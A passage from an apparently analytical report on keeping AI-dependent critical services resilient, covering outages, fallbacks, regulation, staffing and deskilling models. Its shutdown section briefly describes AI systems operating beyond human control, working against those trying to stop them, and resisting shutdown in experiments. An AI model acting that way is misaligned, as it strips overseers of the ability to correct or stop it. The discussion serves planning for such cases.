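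Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, including ChatGPT's, had an outage on 18 November 2025. According to Cloudflare, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file for its bot detection system, which uses machine learning to judge whether a visitor is a person or a program. Cloudflare's systems sent the file across the network even though it was now larger than the company's traffic software allowed, and the software crashed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was working after nearly six.

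AI contributed to this outage because the machine learning model needed a regular supply of data, and the software around it failed when that data came in an unexpected size. The model didn't make a bad judgement. An operator that adds AI to a reliable service also adds the files, databases and update systems that the AI needs, and a fault in any of these can stop the service. ChatGPT's users couldn't reach it, whether or not its model was working.

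Access can also end because a government or supplier deliberately withdraws it. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, far longer than Microsoft's outage lasted. Engineers work to fix a technical outage as fast as they can, but they can't fix a deliberate withdrawal, and nobody knows how long the negotiations will take. Staff who can cope for a day by working overtime could be exhausted after a week.

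The best fallback also depends on who cut off access. If a supplier withdraws its model, an operator can switch to a competitor's model or run an open-weight model on its own computers. If a regulator bans a type of AI, those alternatives may be illegal too, and the operator would then need people or conventional software. Italy's block applied to one chatbot and mostly inconvenienced people like programmers. It shows that a government can cut off access suddenly, but not how a hospital or power company would cope.

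### Services that can stop and services that can't

The ground stop was expensive, but Scribner (2026) reported in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* that all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air when it began landed safely.

An aircraft at the gate is in a safe stopping state, meaning it can stay there without endangering anyone. Since aircraft in the air can't stop safely, controllers still needed a fallback until the last one landed. According to Duffy, radar and communications never went out completely. The FAA also has backup radios, which normally take less than a minute to switch on, and pilots who lose contact can try other frequencies. Scribner notes that these backups don't remove the danger when many centres have problems at once.

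Stopping departures also made the controllers' job easier over time, because each landing left one fewer aircraft to manage with the fallback. In a hospital, by contrast, patients keep arriving, so the workload grows.

In a hypothetical emergency department, 18 patients arrive every hour. Staff can treat 20 an hour when AI helps with notes and scans, but only 15 without it. During a 12-hour outage, the queue grows by three patients an hour and reaches 36. When the AI comes back, staff can shorten the queue by only two an hour, so they need another 18 hours to clear it. The outage would disrupt the department for 30 hours in total, even though staff could still work at three-quarters of their normal pace while the AI was down.

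A department that could treat 24 patients an hour with AI would clear the same queue in six hours. Slack therefore affects how quickly a service recovers as well as whether it survives. Hospitals can reduce the load by postponing routine operations and sending ambulances elsewhere, but sending ambulances elsewhere only works if other hospitals are working normally, and they may not be if they all use the same AI supplier.

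An operator can protect a power grid's equipment by cutting off some customers, as ERCOT did in Texas in 2021, but this is unsafe for people who need heating or medical equipment at home. Restarting a grid after it shuts down is also difficult, because many power stations need electricity from the grid to start.

| Service | What can stop safely | What has to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Air travel | Flights that haven't left | Control of aircraft already in the air |
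| Payroll | Most processing, for a day or two | Payments to people who can't wait |
| Hospital | Routine appointments and operations | Emergency and intensive care |
| Power grid | Supply to some customers, for a short time | Balance between supply and demand, every second |

The danger of interrupting a service that relies on AI depends partly on whether the AI helps with planning or controls the service in real time. SMART mostly helps to plan flights, and if it failed, the FAA could reduce departures until controllers were able to manage. An AI system that balanced a grid from second to second would need a backup that took over automatically, because staff couldn't work out what had happened in time.

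A safe stop is useful only if someone realises it is needed. On 13 November, staff at the centres could see that their radar and radio links were unstable. If the network had delivered steady but slightly wrong aircraft positions, the FAA might have let flights continue.

### What never reaches the record

The failed installation on 21 October was a warning that something was wrong in El Dorado. The public learned of it only because the second attempt stopped the country's air traffic. If the technician had given up again, or if the fibre line had been sound, the first failure would probably have been recorded only in a contractor's log.

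Most near misses leave little public trace. A bank's staff may notice an AI system blocking legitimate payments and correct it before customers complain. A nurse may ignore a wrong recommendation. These events would show how often AI fails and how well people compensate, but when people compensate well, there is little to report. Public records therefore leave out many of the cases in which a fallback worked, and anyone who looked only at famous outages would underestimate how often fallbacks work.

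The records also can't show how common AI failures are. To judge whether six outages in six days is a high rate, researchers would need to know how many services could have failed and how many outages happen in an ordinary week. To find out whether AI makes outages more likely, they would have to compare similar services with and without it, over the same period and using the same definition of an outage. News reports also favour companies with many customers, so a small water company could lose its AI for two days and run its pumps by hand without any press coverage.

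Silent degradation is the hardest kind of failure to find in these records, because incident reports are written only when someone notices a problem. Suppose an update to SMART made it recommend routes that were four minutes too long. Every flight would still arrive, and the extra fuel would look like part of the airlines' normal costs. An investigation would begin only after someone compared those routes with the ones that human planners or an older program would have chosen, and the FAA could make that comparison only if it still had the planners or the program.

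## Rules and frameworks for services that rely on AI

A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan has to follow rules about the AI and rules about the lending service. The rules about AI cover whether its decisions are accurate, fair and explainable. The rules about lending cover how long customers could go without the service and how the bank would carry on after a failure. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that complying with the rules about AI doesn't make a service resilient. A bank whose AI system is accurate, fair and well documented could still be unable to lend when the system's supplier goes down.

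### Rules about AI and rules about services

The European Union's AI Act, the main law about AI systems, sets stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. Its high-risk group includes AI that assesses people's credit and AI used as a safety component in electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic or digital infrastructure. Companies will have to document these systems, design them so that people can oversee them, monitor them after sale and report incidents (Sharma and Pursiainen, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, 2026).

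Most of these high-risk requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems, including those used in credit assessment and critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies.

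In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and added a supplement on generative AI in 2024.

Regulators write resilience rules on the assumption that systems will fail. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires them to manage their technology risks, test their systems, report incidents and monitor their suppliers. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, require firms to identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each. This is the most disruption the firm considers tolerable, such as four hours without card payments. Firms must then show that they could stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions.

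| Rules | Main concern | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether AI systems are safe and respect people's rights | Partly in force; high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How organisations manage risks from AI | Voluntary; available since 2023 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Whether financial firms can withstand technology failures | In force; has applied since January 2025 |
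| UK operational resilience rules | Whether important financial services stay within their impact tolerances | In force; the transition period ended in 2025 |
| UK critical third parties regime | Whether a supplier's failure could threaten the financial system | In force; regulators published detailed rules in November 2024 |

The UK's critical third parties regime covers only suppliers that the Treasury designates. In July 2026, Shelby wrote that commentators expected the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies, but that it had not yet done so.

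Resilience rules for finance already cover AI. DORA treats an AI system that supports a financial service like any other information technology, and the UK rules treat it as a resource that the firm must include in its plans and tests. Shelby thinks firms themselves leave a gap, because the people who check AI for accuracy and fairness rarely share records with the people who plan for outages. He cites no survey of how common this is, but the Bank of England's 2026 survey is consistent with his account, since it found that AI policies were much more common than regular monitoring.

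Shelby probably overstates the contrast when he writes that a firm could meet every requirement for trustworthy AI and remain "wholly exposed". Monitoring after sale, which the AI Act will require for high-risk systems, could catch silent degradation that an outage plan would miss. But finding the problem helps only if someone has the authority to switch to a fallback that works.

Coverage is also patchier for services that use AI only for advice. A demand-forecasting system might not count as a safety component under the AI Act if regulators read the term narrowly, even if a control room could no longer manage without it.

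### Finding and ranking the dependencies

Shelby proposes a five-step AI Resilience Framework. It builds on the records and tests that resilience rules already require of financial firms, so a firm doesn't have to create a separate system for AI. Shelby applies the framework to three invented examples but hasn't tested it in a real firm.

A firm begins by listing the AI components behind each important service, including AI inside purchased software and AI that a team has adopted without telling whoever keeps the firm's records. This step is useful because few firms in the UK survey understood their bought-in AI in depth.

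The firm then ranks each component by how critical it is and how easily the service could manage without it. Shelby calls a component "substitutable" if another model or supplier could replace it, "degradable" if the service could fall back on something more basic, such as manual work or fixed rules, and "irreducible" if it has no workable fallback. The rankings lead to four tiers.

| Tier | Type of AI dependency | What the firm should do |
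|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical, with no workable fallback | Inform the board, plan for losing the supplier and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | Critical, with a replacement or a reduced service available | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse doing so |
| 3 | Less critical, with no workable fallback | Limit its use and check that it isn't becoming critical |
| 4 | Less critical and easy to replace | Apply ordinary monitoring |

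In one of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces its fixed rules for screening transactions with a machine learning model. A review of the model would test whether it catches more suspicious payments than the rules did, but its ranking depends on whether the bank has anything to go back to. If the bank has scrapped the old rules, the model belongs in tier 1. The bank could move it to tier 2 by keeping a set of rules up to date.

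A replacement is useful only if it arrives in time. If a payments service can tolerate four hours of disruption and changing its AI supplier takes three weeks, a contract with a second supplier won't help in an outage. It could still help if the first supplier gave a month's notice that it was withdrawing its model. A firm may therefore need to rank how replaceable a component is for each scenario, since the same component could be easy to replace in one and impossible in another.

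The rankings also depend on judgement. A manager who championed an AI system may be too optimistic about how easily staff could work without it. Shelby suggests developing a score for the time and effort a replacement would take, which would at least make such optimism easier to check.

### Tolerances for wrong answers

Firms can't use an impact tolerance measured in hours to detect a service that is always available but gives increasingly wrong answers. Shelby therefore wants firms to decide in advance how bad an AI system's answers can get before they treat the system as having failed.

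His example is a lender that gradually moves into a new group of customers. Its credit-scoring model still scores every application on time, but the scores become less accurate because the new customers differ from those in its training data. The lender's monitoring system shows no fault because it only checks whether the model is responding.

Suppose the model predicts that 4% of borrowers will fail to repay. That is correct for the lender's established customers, but the true figure for new customers is 10%. Once new customers receive 30% of the loans, 5.8% of all loans go bad, which is 45% more than the model predicted. The model has never gone down, so the lender hasn't breached a tolerance of four hours' downtime.

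Suppose the lender also treats the model as failed if 5% of a month's loans go bad. It makes 1,000 loans a month, so the threshold is 50 bad loans, compared with the expected 40. Even with a perfectly accurate model, 50 or more loans would go bad by chance in about one month in 15, so the lender would sometimes switch to its fallback unnecessarily. Counting five months of loans together would make false alarms very rare, but the lender would take longer to notice a real problem.

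Loans take so long to go bad that the lender also needs an earlier warning. It could compare new applicants' incomes, ages and debts with those in the data used to train the model. A difference wouldn't prove the scores were wrong, but it would be a good reason for experienced staff to check a sample of them.

Monitoring is harder when a firm rents its model, because the supplier may change it without notice. The firm can send the model the same set of cases with known answers every day and check whether its accuracy falls. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the firm should look for a change across many cases and not react to one changed answer.

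There is good evidence that people need help noticing when AI gets worse. In the chess experiment described earlier, players kept following advice after most of it had turned bad. Shelby cites no study showing that a tolerance for wrong answers leads firms to catch failures sooner. But the statistical methods are well established, and a firm could test its own alarm by feeding it worsening results.

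### What a working fallback costs

Shelby's fourth step is to test the fallback. He writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". If a firm plans for people to take over from the AI, it needs enough people who can still do the work, and they must practise it.

One of his examples is an AI assistant that answers customers' enquiries. The service can manage without the assistant as long as the firm keeps a contact centre large enough to take over. The danger is that the firm cuts the centre too far, as the hypothetical control room did with its forecasters.

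Before the firm introduced AI, 100 staff handled all enquiries to its contact centre. The AI now handles 80% of them, which leaves work for 20 people, and the firm keeps 25 to allow for holidays and busy days. If the AI fails, those 25 can meet only 25% of demand.

| Staff | Share of demand met with AI | Share of demand met without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100, before AI | – | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 25% |
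| 40 | 100% | 40% |

If the firm decides it must be able to meet 40% of demand during an outage, it needs 40 staff, 15 more than it would need without the fallback. At £40,000 each, the extra staff cost £600,000 a year. The AI still lets the firm cut 60 posts and save £2.4 million, compared with £3 million if it cut 75, so the fallback uses up a fifth of the saving on staff.

Forty people may not be enough. If they are out of practice and work at 80% of the old staff's speed, the firm needs 50. Even with 40 fully capable staff, 60% of the first day's callers go unanswered. If half of them call back the next day, demand rises to 130% of normal, and the same staff can answer only 31% of calls. The firm would be within its tolerance on the first day and outside it on the second, so a tolerance should state how long the firm must be able to maintain that level of service.

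A cheaper way to provide the extra capacity would be to give the 15 people work that can wait, such as correcting old records, and move them to the contact centre in an outage. The firm would then mainly have to pay for their training and accept delays to their usual work.

Alternatively, the firm could decide that only urgent enquiries have to get through. If a tenth of enquiries are urgent, 25 staff could handle all of them and some of the rest. But they would need a way to tell which are urgent, and the AI may have been doing that sorting. A recorded message asking callers to press a button in an emergency would be crude but would work without the AI.

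The need for enough staff follows from arithmetic. How fast people would work without AI after several years is much less certain, and a firm can find out only by testing them.

### Suppliers that many services share

In the last step, a firm adds up its dependencies on each supplier. In Shelby's example, one AI company provides the model behind a customer assistant, several internal tools and a system that reads new customers' documents. Each use might seem minor, but the firm would lose all of them at once if the supplier failed. Staff who planned to answer customers by hand might also have to check documents by hand that day.

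A firm that tests one service at a time won't notice when two staffing plans rely on the same people. For example, the contact centre may plan to borrow 15 people from the department that checks documents, while that department's own plan relies on the same 15. Either plan would work alone, but the firm couldn't carry out both at once.

Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between the firm's systems and the AI model, so that the firm can change suppliers without rewriting everything. The firm would still have to use its own work to test the second model, because a model that connects without difficulty may handle unusual cases much worse than the first.

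Even a firm that managed all this well couldn't see which suppliers other firms relied on. Only a regulator with information from the whole sector could work out, for example, that half the country's payment services planned to switch to the same backup supplier in an emergency, and that it had room for only a fifth of them.

The evidence for managing shared suppliers is stronger than the evidence for most of the framework. The tests of AI models described earlier measured how often different models make the same mistakes, and the November outages showed that one supplier's failure can reach thousands of organisations. Regulators have little evidence on how well their rules for critical suppliers prevent or limit such failures, because the rules are new.

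### Whether AI needs rules of its own

Shelby reports that the FCA has said repeatedly that it doesn't intend to introduce rules specifically for AI. The FCA argues that detailed rules don't suit a technology that changes within months, and that its existing rules already apply. In May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement warning that AI could carry out cyberattacks faster and more cheaply than skilled people. They asked firms to improve their security, their oversight of suppliers and their ability to recover, but added no new rules.

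The FCA's position is stronger than the gap Shelby describes might suggest. An impact tolerance can already cover the extent of a disruption as well as its length, so without a new law regulators could ask firms to include wrong answers. General rules also apply to whatever replaces today's AI. But each firm has to work out what the rules mean for its own systems, and a firm that does this badly may not find out until something fails.

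Pendleton and colleagues at Carnegie want safeguards in place before changes become too expensive. They address their recommendations to the federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations, and draw on methods that have reduced the risks of earlier technologies. They think the current rush of investment in AI can cover the cost of making it resilient.

The argument for acting early is sensible for physical equipment. If fitting hand-operated valves costs a water company £1 million while a plant is being built and £5 million afterwards, fitting them during construction is cheaper on average when the chance of needing them later is above 20%. The argument is weaker for measures that depend on how a particular AI model works, because next year's model may make them useless.

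Carnegie and the FCA therefore disagree partly because they are discussing different kinds of measure. A requirement that staff be able to open a valve by hand will make sense whatever AI the company uses, but a requirement to run a particular test on a language model may not. Governments could set lasting requirements for fallbacks now and leave detailed AI testing methods to guidance that they can update easily.

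In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical systems such as pumps and power stations. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up ways to govern and test it, and keep human oversight and failsafes. The principles are voluntary, so they will have least effect on operators that are short of money or don't see the danger.

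Other American proposals aim to protect the supply of AI. Besides critical-sector status for AI, ARI wants the government to share more information with companies and pay for security research. Bob Kolasky, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, argues separately in *From Code to Concrete* for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI runs on. The OT Cyber Coalition's November 2026 report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, makes 18 recommendations, mostly to defend industrial equipment against attackers who use AI. It draws on four discussions with nearly 70 people from industry, government and cybersecurity.

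Better protection would make AI outages rarer, but it could also encourage operators to cut their fallbacks further, because a more reliable supplier makes a fallback seem less necessary. These proposals are also based on expert opinion, not on comparisons between places with and without them.

### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Governments would have less need to require resilience if it made firms more money. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that it can. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of business. He bases this partly on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and that leave people little time to intervene. A company or country that loses less to accidents could then overtake one that adopted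 AI earlier.

Jackson illustrates this with a late adopter whose costs from AI accidents are 5% lower than the leader's. He gives no sums of money, so the figures here are invented. If AI brings each company £100 million a year in benefits and accidents cost the leader £95 million, the leader gains £5 million a year. The late adopter's accidents cost £90.25 million, so it gains £9.75 million. If the leader started four years earlier, the late adopter catches up in total gains a little over four years after it starts.

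The result depends on accidents being extremely expensive. If accidents cost the leader only £20 million a year, it gains £80 million and the late adopter gains £81 million, so the late adopter would need 320 years to make up the same head start. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less when accidents are cheap. The saving must also exceed the cost of the measures that produce it.

Many critical services don't face the kind of competition this argument depends on. A household can't usually switch to another water company after a bad week, so the company gains few customers by being more resilient. Most of the harm from a failure may also fall on people outside the company, as in the earlier example of the water company's emergency crew. Jackson notes a related problem among connected firms, where each may hesitate to pay for protection if a failure at a less careful firm could spread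 to it anyway. His argument gives firms a reason to protect their own profits, but it doesn't remove the need for rules to protect the public.

His practical advice doesn't depend on the argument about competition. He wants infrastructure operators to keep older or manual ways of running their systems, even if less efficient, and to include AI accidents in their continuity plans. He also wants limits on how fast AI agents can act and what they can access. For example, if an agent that should order one spare part starts ordering thousands, a limit of 20 orders an hour would cap the damage while someone investigated.

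Engineers can test a limit like this before they need it, and it helps whatever the cause of the agent's mistake. It doesn't protect against an agent that stays under the limit but orders slightly the wrong part every time. A limit that is too low could also cause trouble in an emergency, when a repair crew really needs hundreds of parts.

### Autonomy that changes with the situation

Sharma and Pursiainen, of UiT The Arctic University of Norway, propose "bounded autonomy", in which people have more control over some tasks and in some situations than in others. They argue that AI copes well with variation it has learned from but may behave unpredictably in a crisis unlike anything in its training. They mostly discuss robots that inspect and maintain infrastructure, but also apply the idea to running a power grid.

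| Situation | What people do |
|---|---|
| The grid needs balancing within milliseconds | Set safety limits in advance; the AI acts alone |
| The system is running steadily | Watch the AI and step in if necessary |
| Staff are restoring power after a failure | Approve each important action before it happens |
| A large or unfamiliar crisis develops | Set the goals, priorities and limits |

This is more realistic than requiring a person to approve every action, because some actions are too fast for that, and a person who approves hundreds of routine ones a day will probably stop reading them. Sharma and Pursiainen also draw on two technical documents that international standards bodies published in 2024, and conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can see what the AI is doing, interrupt it and take control in time.

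People receive the most work when they are under the most pressure. Suppose an AI system proposes 120 actions an hour while operators restore a grid, and each action takes two minutes to check. Each hour's actions take four hours to check, so the control room needs four people who do nothing else. A single operator would have to slow the restoration to a quarter of its speed or approve most of the actions unchecked.

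The change also needs a trigger. If the AI decides when a situation is unusual, it may mistake a crisis for a normal day and carry on alone. Simple measurements that don't depend on the AI would be safer. For instance, the system could require human approval whenever the grid's frequency leaves its normal range or two independent meters disagree. These triggers would miss some crises, so staff should also be able to take control whenever they are worried.

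Sharma and Pursiainen base their proposal for bounded autonomy on laws, standards and earlier research. The design is plausible, but they haven't tested it, and there is no evidence yet that it performs better. They recognise that stress and too many alerts make people's decisions worse. Weak evidence from the study of airline pilots is another reason for caution, as it suggests that flying with the automation partly off could be harder than flying with it fully off. An operator could test the proposal in a simulator by giving some crews a fixed level of autonomy and others a level that changes, then creating the same faults for both.

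### Switching AI off on purpose

People may need to turn off an AI system, for example because an attacker has taken control of it or it has started doing things that nobody authorised. Most continuity plans assume instead that everyone wants the AI back as soon as possible. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers extreme cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. He argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know that society can cope with it.

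The same reasoning applies to smaller emergencies. Suppose officials suspect that someone has tampered with an AI system that several hospitals use. If they are right and leave it running, it will cause £100 million of harm. Turning it off would prevent all of that harm but cause £10 million of harm through delayed treatment. On these figures, they should turn it off only if they think the chance of tampering is above 10%. If the hospitals have good fallbacks and a shutdown would cause only £2 million of harm, the threshold falls to 2%.

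A fallback lets people turn off an AI system on weaker evidence of a problem, which usually means acting earlier. This benefit doesn't appear in an ordinary calculation of outage costs. It is also a reason to keep a fallback for a system that almost never breaks down, because people may still need to turn it off.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as many AI agents reacting to each other too fast for people to follow, from cases where an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too far. These can act before people have time to confer. An AI system that resists might adapt to a fixed response, so he wants officials to have a series of stronger measures prepared and authorised in advance.

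His claim that preparation makes leaders more willing to act rests on reasoning rather than data. Some AI systems have resisted shutdown in experiments, but there is no record of a government deciding whether to shut down AI across a country's critical services. His advice is still worth following because the same fallbacks help in smaller emergencies, such as ordinary outages.

Someone also needs the authority to order a shutdown. Jackson points out that emergency services may have clear authority to cut the power to a burning building, but cutting off a data centre they suspect of disrupting the local grid would be much more complicated, because it might hold systems belonging to hundreds of other organisations, including a hospital. He recommends deciding in advance who can give the order, and building data centres so that operators can isolate one customer's system without turning off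 the rest. In the ground stop of 13 November, blocking two sites was enough to steady the air traffic network once engineers had identified them.

Officials who order an AI system turned off need to be able to reach each other. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* warns that rules for AI assume institutions can keep enforcing them, but staff, equipment and lines of authority may be the first things to fail in a crisis. If the emergency services' communications run on the same AI, turning it off could cut off the people who have to carry out the order. Jackson recommends preparing other ways to communicate.

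A shutdown drill should differ from an outage drill in at least two ways. A shutdown order might cover every product that uses the same model, including the backup, so the firm has to know which model each product uses. The firm also can't assume that service will resume as soon as engineers fix a fault. Gruetzemacher argues that officials should remove the threat before they lift the restrictions, because the threat may otherwise return. A hospital might therefore have to work without AI until investigators are sure that the system is safe.

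## The skills a fallback needs and how much practice keeps them

A hospital that might have to work for weeks without AI needs staff who can still do the work. Manual fallback can require several skills, and people can be good at one and poor at another. The table gives a task for each skill in the hypothetical control room.

| Skill | A task that needs it | A way to practise it |
|---|---|---|
| Running the service without AI | Forecasting tomorrow's demand by hand | Regular shifts without AI |
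| Noticing that AI is wrong | Spotting that a forecast ignores a new data centre | Checking forecasts that include planted errors |
| Taking over midway | Finishing a 30-step restoration after an AI agent stops at step 14 | Simulator sessions in which the AI stops without warning |
| Improvising in a new situation | Supplying a hospital after a flood cuts both of its usual lines | Drills with a scenario that staff haven't seen |
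| Switching suppliers | Moving the forecast to another company's model within an hour | Running a day's work through the second model |
| Teaching newcomers | Showing a recruit who has only approved AI forecasts how to make one | Pairing recruits with experienced staff on unaided shifts |

Running the service by hand is the easiest of these skills to test. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible harm it considers, because people do worse on tests they used to pass. The remedy, restoring the practice that AI displaced, is also simple in principle. But the loss is visible only if someone tested the staff before they began using AI and has kept testing them.

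As AI improves, operators get fewer chances to practise noticing its errors. If one daily forecast in a thousand is badly wrong, an operator will see a bad one about every three years. Trainers can plant errors instead, as long as these never reach the live system. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu et al.) recommends training people with both good and misleading advice, and having them record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

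An operator who takes over a 30-step power restoration at step 14 has to find out which lines are live before touching anything. Someone who could carry out the whole procedure from the beginning might still get this wrong, so some drills should start in the middle.

People who rely on AI could lose the ability to improvise without anyone noticing for years. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes a model in which they keep performing acceptably in familiar conditions while becoming less able to adapt to new ones. This is a hypothesis, but it is a good reason to vary the scenario between drills.

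Switching suppliers depends mostly on knowing which products use the failing model, who can approve the change and what the second model tends to get wrong. That knowledge goes out of date with every software update, and often one engineer has most of it. Liu and colleagues suggest checking after each exercise whether every difficult case went to the same specialist.

Teaching people to work without AI depends on having someone who has done it. Suppose a control room has 30 staff, hires one a year and keeps each for 30 years. Ten years after AI takes over forecasting, a third of the staff have never forecast without it. After 25 years, only five people have done so, and all of them will retire within five years. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that AI agents are likely to take over the simple tasks that juniors learn from. It proposes tracking each junior's progress and giving them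 tasks slightly beyond what they can do.

### A model of practice and forgetting

*The enrichment paradox*, by Park, Kim and Han, offers a mathematical model of how much practice a skill needs. H is a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work that the person delegates to AI. Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = a(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

The first term is learning, which comes only from the work people do themselves. Learning is slow for someone with almost no skill and for someone near full skill. The second term is forgetting, which increases with delegation. The numbers a and b set the speed of learning and forgetting, and the small number ε (0.01) lets someone with no skill start to learn.

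Delegation changes too:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD̄D(1 − D)

K is the AI's ability, measured on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are. They also copy their colleagues, whose average delegation is D̄. The parameters γ and δ set the strength of these two influences.

When K is below 1, the model has two stable states. People either have full skill and delegate nothing, or have no skill and delegate everything. Delegating lowers a person's skill, and lower skill makes delegating more attractive, so small differences at the start can lead to opposite outcomes.

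Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps. Average skill ended above 0.80 when the AI's ability was below 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when the AI's ability was 0.85, and at 0.16 when it was 0.90. Skill fell most steeply near 0.85, which they call a critical threshold. The threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the model's other settings, such as the rates of learning and forgetting.

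The researchers describe the threshold as a hypothesis, because nobody has observed it in real workers. It also seems to depend on people's initial skill and how much work they delegate at first. The simulated people started with a skill of 0.8 and delegated 10% of their work. When the researchers started the equations at a skill of 0.95 and 2% delegation, skill stayed close to 1 for any AI ability below 1.

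The threshold would be a poor guide to action even if it were real, because AI has already passed it. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI model's scores on professional and academic tests by those of human experts. On that measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and models from 2024 and 2025 reached 0.94 to 0.96. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may overstate how well AI does real work.

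### How much practice is enough

An operator can stop delegation from creeping up by requiring staff to do a fixed share of the work unaided. Call that share p, so that D = 1 − p. Skill settles where learning equals forgetting. Leaving out the small term ε, this happens when aH(1 − H)p = bH(1 − p). Dividing both sides by H and rearranging gives

H = 1 − (b/a)(1 − p)/p

The skill survives only if p is greater than b/(a + b). With less practice than that, forgetting outpaces learning at every level of skill, and H falls almost to zero.

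Suppose people learn ten times as fast as they forget, so b/a is 0.1. Doing 20% of the work unaided then keeps skill at 0.6, but doing 10% keeps it at only 0.1. The table compares this case with two pairs of rates from the paper, one fitted to school test scores and one used in its simulations.

| Share of work done unaided | Skill if b/a = 0.1 | Skill at the school-score rates (b/a = 0.31) | Skill at the simulation rates (b/a = 0.6) |
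|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Minimum share | 9% | 24% | 37.5% |

Park and colleagues recommend working without AI on 20% of tasks, or one day a week, which they say preserves most of people's capability. By their equation, that would be too little practice at either pair of rates they use.

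The 20% rule does slightly better in their simulation. Skill ended at 0.305 with the rule and 0.159 without it, which is the basis for their claim that the rule preserves 92% more capability. But 0.305 is less than half of the starting skill and below 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience. 40% practice was the only level they tested that ended with skill above 0.5.

The simulation probably also includes more practice than the rule requires. In it, AI can do about 70% of the tasks. If people do the other 30% themselves, plus a fifth of what AI could do, their unaided share is 44%. The formula then gives a skill of 0.24, fairly close to the simulated result. If a manager applied the 20% rule in a job where AI can do everything, staff would do only 20% of the work unaided.

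The school-score estimate of 24% is also uncertain. It comes from mathematics results in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with each country's internet use as a proxy for delegation. The learning rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.038, so with the forgetting rate held at 0.004, the minimum share of practice could be from about 10% to 33%. Internet use is also a crude measure of how much mathematics pupils hand over to machines, and scores may have fallen for other reasons, such as curriculum changes or the pandemic.

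Park and colleagues also estimated forgetting rates from single results in four fields, including the Turkish school experiment, the Polish colonoscopy study and simulator tests of pilots. They acknowledge that one result can't test the shape of a curve. They set the learning rate to 1 in every case, so the estimates don't measure the ratio b/a, which determines the minimum. Taken literally, the estimates would imply that pilots need to fly by hand only 0.2% of the time.

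Some of these results may not measure forgetting, since the Turkish students were still learning the material. The estimate of a 38% loss of skill among pilots is based on a 38% failure rate, which is only right if nearly all of them would once have passed.

### Whether there is a minimum at all

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a different answer because it uses an equation in which forgetting slows as skill disappears. If a fixed share p of the work is done unaided, skill settles at p/(p + Δ(1 − p)), where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. If Δ is 0.1, doing 20% of the work unaided keeps skill at 0.71, and doing 10% keeps it at 0.53. Skill declines smoothly as practice falls, and there is no minimum share of unaided work.

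This matters when practice time is scarce. Suppose there is enough time for ten operators to each do 10% of their work unaided, or for five of them to do 20%. In the Park model, with b/a at 0.1, ten operators would each keep a skill of 0.1, while five would each keep 0.6, so it would be better to concentrate practice on a few people. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, ten would each keep 0.53 and five would each keep 0.71. Spreading the practice then preserves more skill in total, although training five might still be better if the job needs a skill of 0.6.

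Neither paper shows which equation is right. An operator could find out by giving some staff 10% practice and others 20%, then testing both groups each year.

Huang and Vishnoi's model, like the others, has two stable states when people choose for themselves how much to delegate, and a better AI widens the range of starting points that lead to lost skill. Performance can improve at first and later fall below what it would have been without AI. This is an argument for setting practice time by rule, because staff who judge by this month's results will see little reason to practise.

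Keeping an expert's skill also takes less practice than training a newcomer. In the Park model with b/a at 0.1, a beginner who works unaided 20% of the time at first learns about one-eighth as fast as one who always works unaided. Recruits may therefore need a long period without AI before they move to the experts' practice schedule.

The paper's equations don't support its claim that lost skill is practically impossible to recover. The paper estimates that someone with no skill would need about 2,000 time steps to get back to 0.5 after the AI was removed, but solving its skill equation with the same settings gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Under full delegation, skill also takes about that long to fall from 0.8 to 0.05. If the model is right, a service can retrain its staff, but it would have to start long before an outage.

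### How fast unused skills fade

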